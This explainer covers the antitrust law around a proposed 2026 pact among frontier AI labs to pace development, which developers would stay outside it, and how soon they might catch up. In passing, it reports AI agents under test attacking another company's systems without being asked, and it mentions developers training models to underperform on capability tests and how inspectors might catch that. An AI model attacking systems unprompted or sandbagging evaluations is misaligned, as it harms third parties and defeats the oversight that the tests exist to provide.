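# How far a government-approved AI pause reaches: developers who do not sign, and the rules that could cover them

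## What a government-approved pause is, and whom it binds

A government-approved AI pause is an agreement among competing artificial intelligence companies to halt or slow the improvement of their most capable models. The government permits the agreement so that it does not break competition law. An AI model is the trained system behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier, and a small number of companies build them. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, one of these companies, called on the industry to slow down together, which he called "pacing". The heads of Anthropic's main rivals endorsed versions of the idea.

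The companies that join such an agreement are its signatories. Everyone else who builds or improves AI models, from a large rival to a university laboratory, is an outside developer. Government approval protects signatories from some or all of the lawsuits that their agreement would otherwise lead to. It places no obligation on outside developers, who remain as free as before to train new models.

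### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read Section 1 to cover only unreasonable restraints. The offence also requires an agreement, so a company that decides alone to delay its next model does not violate Section 1. Its rivals may do the same if each decides independently.

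Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. They look at the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, namely price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output, are illegal per se, meaning without this weighing, because judges have found that they nearly always harm competition. A plaintiff then has to prove the agreement but not its effects, and the defendants cannot use good motives as a defense. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice between these tests decisive for the legality of pacing agreements.

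A pause looks much like an output restriction, because its signatories promise one another not to develop or release products that would otherwise compete. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that safety may fail as a defence even under the milder test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the Court would not consider an argument that competition was too dangerous in a particular industry.

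The worst risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction, so Felstead suggests that a court might still treat a monitored pause more leniently if a failed safety test triggered it. A company's lawyers must weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy. Firm commitments, duties to notify one another, inspections, and penalties for defectors all make a pause more likely to hold, but each is also evidence that an agreement exists.

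### The coordinated-pausing scheme of 2023

Well before the companies asked for a pause, researchers had worked out how one might operate. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. The developer of the failed model then contains it, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. All the developers resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

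This scheme differs from a general moratorium because nothing stops until a test finds something dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, demanded a general moratorium of six months in a 2023 open letter, and no company observed it. Under the scheme, a pause covers training, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), deployment, customers' access to similar models already on sale, and publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett left two hard definitions open: how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another company's model must be to fall under it.

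They described four versions, which differ in how firmly they commit a developer:

- In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk, since nobody has agreed to anything.
- In the collective version, developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. Felstead rates the risk here as significantly higher, because the signatories commit themselves to curtail supply.
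- In the auditor version, one outside body tests the models of several developers, each of which has its own contract with the auditor and promises to pause if any model fails. That is easier to defend in court, although one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market.
- In the statutory version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities. Felstead's view is that the antitrust problem then largely disappears, because companies that obey a legal command are not conspiring.

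Only the statutory version binds a developer that refuses to take part. The collective and auditor versions tighten the commitments of companies that were already willing. Alaga and Schuett hoped that a developer that runs no tests might still feel strong public pressure to stop once people learned that others had found a danger and paused. Such pressure works best on a company with a reputation to protect, and regulators cannot enforce it.

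### Four ways for a government to permit an agreement

US law offers rivals three ways to get some protection, and Congress could create another. They differ mainly in who can still take the signatories to court.

| Route | Who grants it | What signatories gain | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | A statement that the Department does not intend to challenge the conduct described | The Federal Trade Commission, states, private plaintiffs, and the Department itself if it changes its mind |
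| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress, through a standing statute | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages for ventures that file a notice | Everyone, on those milder terms |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The President or a delegate, after a finding by the Attorney General | A defence against federal and similar state antitrust claims | Anyone who can show that the conduct went beyond the agreement |
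| New statutory exemption | Congress | As much immunity as Congress writes | Whoever Congress leaves free to do so |

A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a **business review letter** by describing in writing what it plans to do. The letter states the Division's present enforcement intentions and covers only the facts disclosed. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, such letters are a form of agency guidance, which governs only the agencies' own enforcement discretion, though judges may find it persuasive. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, did something similar for a whole industry, announcing that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That precedent helps companies that want to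 exchange reports of attacks or model failures, but it helps much less with an agreement on the speed of development, which involves output and strategy.

**National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** Congress passed the Act in 1984 so that rivals could pool research without automatically violating antitrust law, and later extended it to joint production. The Act protects joint ventures, but its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the parties' other research and development. Rival laboratories could therefore use it to build safety tests together, but a mutual promise to train fewer or smaller models is close to the opposite of what Congress meant to protect. Holland & Knight accordingly describes the Act's protection as only partial and recommends that companies approach the government before agreeing on anything.

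**Defense Production Act.** Section 708 of this Korean War statute lets the President sponsor a voluntary agreement among private companies after finding a possible direct threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A company that keeps to the terms then has a defence in antitrust suits, though it must prove that defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the provision in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical goods during the Covid-19 pandemic.

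Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025. The expiry clause exempts section 708, so the power to sponsor voluntary agreements survives a lapse unless Congress repeals or amends it separately. A company should still check the current text before relying on it. The larger doubt is whether section 708 covers a pause. Past agreements under it organised the supply of things the country needed, whereas a pause would hold something back, and nobody has tested whether a President could call that a contribution to national defence. Using section 708 would also require a President who wants a slowdown.

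Congress could pass a new exemption from antitrust law, as it has for union organising and parts of the insurance business. This is the only route that could completely block suits by private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, if Congress chose to do so, but it would not protect a company from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere. Agencies can explain how they read an existing exemption, as the FTC did for workers in January 2025, but they cannot create a new one.

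In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust specialists (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would have welcomed agency guidance, including business review letters. One panellist said that industries have long written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Because the panel was a selected group and the Chamber published no count, the answers suggest which way specialists lean but little about how strongly.

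### A permission puts no duty on anyone who stays out

If four companies sign a pause and Congress exempts it from antitrust law, the exemption protects those four from lawsuits over the pause. It does not change the legal position of a fifth company that has a model almost as good as theirs and declines to join. The fifth company breaks no law by starting its next training run, the four have no contract with it to enforce, and no official has a rule to apply against it. The same would be true under a business review letter, a registered research venture or a section 708 agreement, because each removes or reduces a liability without creating an obligation.

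Even the four companies are bound only by their own contract. The exemption does not require them to sign, or to stay once the contract lets them leave. Approval helps them enforce the contract against one another, because courts are reluctant to enforce a contract that itself violates antitrust law. Congress could also attach conditions for companies that use an exemption, such as inspections, public reporting or an expiry date.

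Signatories might try to pressure the fifth company to follow the pause, for instance by refusing to sell it computing power, but permission to agree on the pace of development would not automatically cover joint action against a competitor. For this reason, lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to assess the exclusionary effects of any collaboration.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same distinction in September 2026 while asking for the permission. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that the most effective method of pacing is regulation of all US frontier companies, which "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Three months earlier, Anthropic had said a worthwhile pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same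 conditions and be able to check on each other. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Competition officials see outside developers as worth keeping. If the leading companies slow down together, customers can still get better products from an outsider that does not, and the prospect of losing business to it limits how far the leaders can abuse their agreement. The critic in The American Conservative fears that regulation following an agreement would instead burden newcomers with costs that only established firms can bear. Whether outside developers undermine a pause or provide a useful check on the leading companies depends on how dangerous one thinks the next generation of models is. The antitrust statutes make no provision for that question, which is one reason the companies took it to Washington.

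### From the September essay to the December milestones

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he believed this had sharply sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

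His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their work, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The legal difficulty is in the second step, the coordination among companies. According to Holland & Knight, his proposed limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

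How much protection the companies wanted is less clear. Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, described the waiver's purpose as letting laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let companies plan a pause, but they would still need an exemption for the slowdown itself to carry it out without antitrust risk.

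Officials replied with suspicion. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, meaning that the leaders wanted barriers against newcomers. His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing law contains no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concrete concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a model. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's post, argued that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. His argument is sound for joint testing and warnings about vulnerabilities, but it does not settle whether a joint slowdown would need an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that members of Congress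 and some smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

Private plaintiffs moved faster than the agencies. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief's confirmation that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several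 weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Their allegations are unproven, and endorsing an idea in public is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. A business review letter would not prevent such suits, because the Justice Department cannot waive a consumer's right to sue.

The administration chose a different instrument. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The longest published extracts, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commit each company to four layers of control:

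- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is not a pause, because nothing in its four layers limits how much computing a company uses, when it trains or how fast its models improve. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names neither a common auditor nor a testing method. The signatories wrote of the responsibilities of "every company that is training and deploying frontier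 models", but only six companies promised anything. They said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei went further in a second essay at the end of November, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), and proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

On 3 December officials met the six signatories to set dates. CNA, citing the White House statement, reported that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The listed commitments do not limit training or the pace of progress.

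As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that the US government has approved a pause by any route. The plaintiffs in *Buist* asserted in September that no waiver or exemption existed, antitrust specialists were still debating in mid-November whether companies should get one, and the Justice Department was only considering new guidance. A request for a business review letter could be pending without public notice. A letter, if granted, would protect only the companies that requested it, and only against action by the Department.

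## Defining the paused activity and listing who is left outside

A pause agreement has to state which activity stops before anyone can tell which developers it covers. A ban on training would restrict a laboratory that trains a large model but sells nothing, but not a company that only sells another developer's model. A ban on release would do the reverse. The 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett covered both training and release, while the companies' 2026 proposals do not specify which would stop.

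The government has not publicly settled the definition either. On the day of the Accord, Trump signed an order that gave agencies 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", according to Business Standard. In August, officials had met the leading companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described the complaints that followed from smaller laboratories, which cannot tell whether unpublished rules apply to them.

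*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the most detailed set of options for defining the paused activity. It defines "pacing" as delaying the date at which companies in a given jurisdiction develop models above a chosen level of capability. It lists several things a rule could act on, including measured capability, how a company divides its computing power, the use of AI in research, and public release. Each choice leaves different developers outside the rule.

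### Training runs above a compute level

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP about 320,000.

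Which Chinese companies matter depends on which of those two levels is used. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly one million H100s. A company with 3% of that stock could complete the smaller run in three months, while the larger run would need about a third of it. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it uses the rated speed of Huawei's chips, which may overstate their real performance.

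At the lower level, the outside developers who could still carry out the paused activity include Microsoft, Amazon, the larger Chinese technology companies and any start-up with enough money to rent a large cluster. At the higher level, few outside developers besides Microsoft and Amazon remain a concern. University groups are not a concern at either level.

A pause defined by a compute limit misses much of the work that improves models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing on experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, or train a smaller one on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), without coming near the limit.

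The AI Futures Project prefers to regulate how a company divides its computing. In its example, a company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. Requiring 100% for outside customers would amount to a pause. Developers who have not signed could weaken even this version, because a signatory could pay one of them to generate training data. The group therefore wants signatories to promise not to buy AI-generated data.

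### Models above a capability level

A capability level depends only on what a model can do, however its developer built it. It therefore covers a developer that reaches the frontier with less compute, through distillation or better methods, while a compute level might not. Measuring capability usually means combining many tests into one score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a possible measure.

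If the pause threshold is set at the current frontier, no outside developer can do the paused activity on day one. If it is set lower, some already can, and if it stays fixed, more will be able to each year. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and developers behind the frontier are improving too. A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the list of outsiders short, but it would also let the signatories keep advancing.

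The choice of tests can change which developers a pause leaves out. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a new version, in which tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the score. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A pause that covered every model within five points of the leader would have included a Chinese open-weight model under the old index and none under the new one.

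Developers can also train a model to underperform on a test. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill and by reviewing how the company trained it. Both methods require access to the company's internal models, which an outside developer has no duty to give. Until an outside developer releases a model, nobody else can check whether it has crossed the level.

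### The use of AI to improve AI

One definition of the paused activity targets recursive self-improvement. In the AI Futures Project's version, a company may use a model in its own AI research only if that model finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's forecasting model suggests that this rule would slow progress less than limits on computing when AI is less capable, and more when AI is more capable. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research, and the group thinks they could learn to do this.

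Read literally, the definition puts almost every outside developer on the list, because even a programmer at a small AI start-up who uses a coding assistant is using AI to improve AI. A workable rule would need a minimum size or capability. Developers with few chips would then probably no longer be a concern, since automated research needs computing power both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas.

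The nine-month rule would also let a signatory sell a new model to the public at once but not use it in its own research for nine months. An outside developer could buy access and use the model in research from the first day. The AI Futures Project counts the early public release as a benefit, because society would see a model before its maker could use it to build the next one. In an agreement with few members, however, the delay would give outsiders an advantage unless sellers restricted research use.

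### Release to the public

Defining the pause as a ban on releasing new models makes it easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale or published its weights. The non-signatories of concern are then those that release models, including the Chinese and European developers that publish weights. A secretive research company would fall outside this definition, however capable its internal models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said in 2024 that it would sell nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence, so a ban on release would not affect its work until then.

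Under a release pause, the signatories could keep training and using stronger models internally as well. The pause would protect the public from misuse of new models but do little about recursive self-improvement or an accident during testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project lists public release as a possible target, but none of its four main proposals relies on it.

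### The Accord's signatories as an example

A realistic starting point for a pause would be for the six signatories of the White House Accord to agree to stop improving their most capable models. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are frontier laboratories, while the sixth signatory, Nvidia, earns its money mainly from chips. By the December meeting, the White House was listing SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, in xAI's place, according to CNA.

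Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, along with Amazon's founder, among those who attended the signing but did not sign. Attending without signing does not show that a company would refuse a pause. Microsoft and Amazon build their own large models, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes their laboratories as apparently much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

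The table lists eleven developers outside this group. The scores come from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, where the best model had 58 points in late October. The ranks come from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

| Developer | Country | Recent model or funding | Weights published | Public evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | Own large models | Yes, for its small Phi models | Behind Google and Meta, in Epoch AI's judgement |
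| Amazon | United States | Own large models (Nova) | No | Behind Google and Meta, in Epoch AI's judgement |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 | Yes | 20 points |
| Reflection AI | United States | $2 billion raised in October 2025 | Promised | None at that date |
| Safe Superintelligence | United States and Israel | $2 billion raised in April 2025 | No model released at that date | None at that date |
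| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Yes | 26 points |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 46 points |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4 Max | Yes, for many earlier Qwen models | 9th in front-end coding |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 32 points |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | Yes | 32 points |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6 | Yes | 30th in front-end coding |

The scores for DeepSeek and Zhipu come from 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, Mistral's from Raschka (2026), and the one for Thinking Machines' small model from Artificial Analysis (2026). In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral published those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI may have raised more money since 2025, and neither had released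 a frontier model by the dates shown.

The list is not complete. A November test of 19 models, covered in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), included models from three more Chinese developers, ByteDance, MiniMax and StepFun. Each scored about 42 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored almost 74.

### Three measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of the paused activity that signatories carry out. The six companies' coverage ranges from under two fifths to all of it, depending on what one counts.

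| What one counts | Share covered by the six signatories |
|---|---|
| Six highest-scoring models, Artificial Analysis index, October 2026 | 100% |
| Ten highest-ranked models, Arena overall ranking, November 2026 | 100% |
| Ten highest-ranked models, Arena front-end coding ranking, November 2026 | 90% |
| Thirty highest-ranked models, Arena front-end coding ranking, November 2026 | At most 70% |
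| All AI computing in operation worldwide, end of 2025 | About 38% to 51% |
| Computing of the five signatory laboratories plus all Chinese-owned AI chips, end of 2025 | About 86% |
| Organisations within about a year of the frontier, autumn 2026 | 5 of 6 to 5 of 9 |

**Top models.** Anthropic and OpenAI made the five best models on the October index, and Google made the sixth. Only Google, Anthropic and Meta had models in the overall top ten of the Arena results for 23 to 29 November, published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking column on the Chinese news site IT之家. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranked ninth in front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). At least nine of the top thirty models in that category came from outside developers, eight of them Chinese models and one from Thinking Machines. Arena ranks models by users' preferences, so a high rank is stronger evidence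 that people like a model's answers than that it has dangerous capabilities.

These shares depend heavily on a few members. Anthropic had six of the overall top ten models, so without it the other five signatories would have held four of the ten places.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same rated speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, but some of the estimates have wide ranges. DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

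The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five laboratories therefore used about 38% of the total in the first case and 51% in the second. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, image generators, scientific models and smaller companies' products, so most of it poses no immediate threat to a pause.

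In a narrower comparison, the five laboratories' share is higher. They would have had about 86% of the combined computing even if Chinese companies had devoted every AI chip they owned to competing with them. This figure leaves out the laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon, whose computing nobody outside those companies has estimated well. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) began with the largest US developers and do not yet include the leading Chinese ones.

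Both calculations concern who uses the chips. Ownership is distributed differently, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the three that did not sign owned roughly a third. The figures are nearly a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic were adding chips faster than the rest of the world, so the signatories' share of use has probably risen since.

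Counting the organisations near the frontier requires a rule for converting test scores into time. On Epoch's index, a year of progress equals about 14 points, so a developer within 14 points of the best model trails by about a year or less. Since 2023, the best Chinese model has trailed the best US model by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. At least one outside organisation has therefore been within a year of the frontier most of the time.

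Naming the organisations requires judgement, because the Artificial Analysis scores do not translate directly into months. Moonshot is the clearest case, since its 46 points in October were close to the 50 of Google's best model. Alibaba qualifies because of one coding ranking, where its model matched recent OpenAI models within the margin of error. Zhipu was within single digits of first place in July, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, but far behind on the harder October index. DeepSeek also scored poorly overall in October but beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a demanding coding test, 28% to 25.7%.

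A strict count adds only Moonshot to the five signatory laboratories, making signatories five of six organisations, while a generous count adds all four Chinese developers, making them five of nine. The place of xAI, a signatory, is also open to question, because its Grok 4.7 ranked below models from all the Chinese developers except Zhipu in the November front-end ranking.

### Why the measures disagree and when to use each

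The share of top models is high because a few companies fill most of the places with several versions of their own products. The compute share is low because its total includes every kind of AI work, and the narrower comparison is high because it excludes most of it. The count of organisations gives Moonshot and Google equal weight, although Google has far more chips.

Looking at the top models is the right way to judge whether a pause would stop the most capable models from improving next month. By that measure, the six signatories cover nearly everything, provided that none of them leaves. The measure is a poor guide to what happens six months later, because it leaves out developers just below the cut-off.

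Computing capacity helps show who could carry out very large training runs and who would have to cooperate in enforcing limits on them. For a pause defined by training compute, the figures would ideally count only computing used for research and training. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and training and half to serve customers, but few developers publish such a split. Epoch's totals therefore also include computing that would continue during a pause.

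The number of organisations near the frontier is the best guide to how long an agreement would last. If a single outside developer catches up, the six signatories may no longer be willing to wait, even if they still own most of the chips and hold most of the top ranks. The strongest outsider therefore matters more than the average one, and in late 2026 that was a Chinese developer on every public ranking cited above.

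None of the three measures fits a pause on using AI to improve AI. Measuring that activity would require figures on how much of its research each company has automated with its models, collected in the same way across companies. Anyone judging such a proposal would have to make those figures a condition of approval.

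## Estimating how soon outside developers would catch up

An agreement among the leading companies can last only until an outside developer gets close enough to make them abandon it. How soon that happens depends partly on how far behind the outsider starts, whether the signatories stop or only slow down, and how much the outsider relies on their work. Chinese developers, for example, learn a good deal from American models, so slower progress by the leading American companies would probably slow them too.

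The model below combines these three factors. It is this reference's own simplification, and nobody has tested it against a real pause.

### A simple model of catching up

The model has three inputs:

- **L** is the lag, the number of months by which the outside developer trails the frontier at the normal pace of progress.
- **r** is the signatories' speed during the pause, as a fraction of their normal speed. A full halt means r = 0, and no pause at all means r = 1.
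- **d** is the share of the outsider's progress that depends on the frontier advancing. An outsider with d = 0 would improve just as fast if the signatories vanished. An outsider with d = 1 can only follow.

Suppose that both sides normally make one month of progress each month, so that the lag stays the same. During a pause the signatories make only r months of progress per month. The outsider's independent progress, 1 − d, continues as before, while its dependent progress slows with the frontier, from d to d × r. Adding the two parts gives:

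outsider's speed = (1 − d) + dr = 1 − d(1 − r)

The gap closes at the difference between the outsider's speed and the signatories' speed:

closing speed = 1 − d(1 − r) − r = (1 − d)(1 − r)

Dividing the lag by the closing speed gives the time to catch up:

**time to catch up = L / ((1 − d)(1 − r))**

If an outsider trails by four months, its progress does not depend on the frontier, and the signatories go at half speed, it catches up in 4 / (1 × 0.5) = 8 months. If half of its progress depends on the frontier, catching up takes 16 months at the same slowdown. If the signatories stop completely and the outsider's progress does not depend on the frontier, it catches up in four months.

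| Lag (L) | Dependence (d) | Full halt (r = 0) | Half speed (r = 0.5) | Three-quarter speed (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 7 months | 0 | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

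A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full halt but delays the frontier by the same amount. In the 16-month case above, the signatories make eight months of progress instead of 16, a delay of eight months. A full halt with the same lag and dependence also delays the frontier by eight months. In general, the delay is L / (1 − d), whatever the value of r.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. With a lag of four months, the model gives a delay of one year only if two thirds of the outsider's progress depends on the frontier, and two years only if five sixths does. With a lag of 12 months, the delay is one year even if none of the outsider's progress depends on the frontier, and two years if half does.

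Signatories would probably end the pause before their lead was gone. If they would end it with M months of lead left, L − M replaces L in the formula. A seven-month lead with a dependence of one half lasts 28 months at half speed, but the pause would last only 16 months if signatories ended it with three months of lead left.

The value of r is also hard to infer from the terms of an agreement. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. A laboratory that gave up half its research computing would therefore lose less ground than one might expect. Judging a proposal requires an estimate of how fast the signatories' models would still improve, which cannot be inferred from their remaining share of chips alone.

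### How far behind outsiders are

The lag is usually measured by counting the months between the release of an outside developer's model and the release of the first model from a leading company to reach the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher.

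This method measures how long ago the leaders were at the outsider's current level. The catch-up model requires as an input the time the outsider would take to reach the leaders' level. The two are equal when progress is steady, but a leader that has just made a large jump can be four months ahead by the first measure and much further ahead by the second.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. At the trend of 14 points a year, however, closing an 8-point gap takes almost seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

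The scores are also imprecise. In April 2026, Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, has measured the lag in one risky field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of hacking test:

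- AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.
- AISI also let models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, ten times each. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it.

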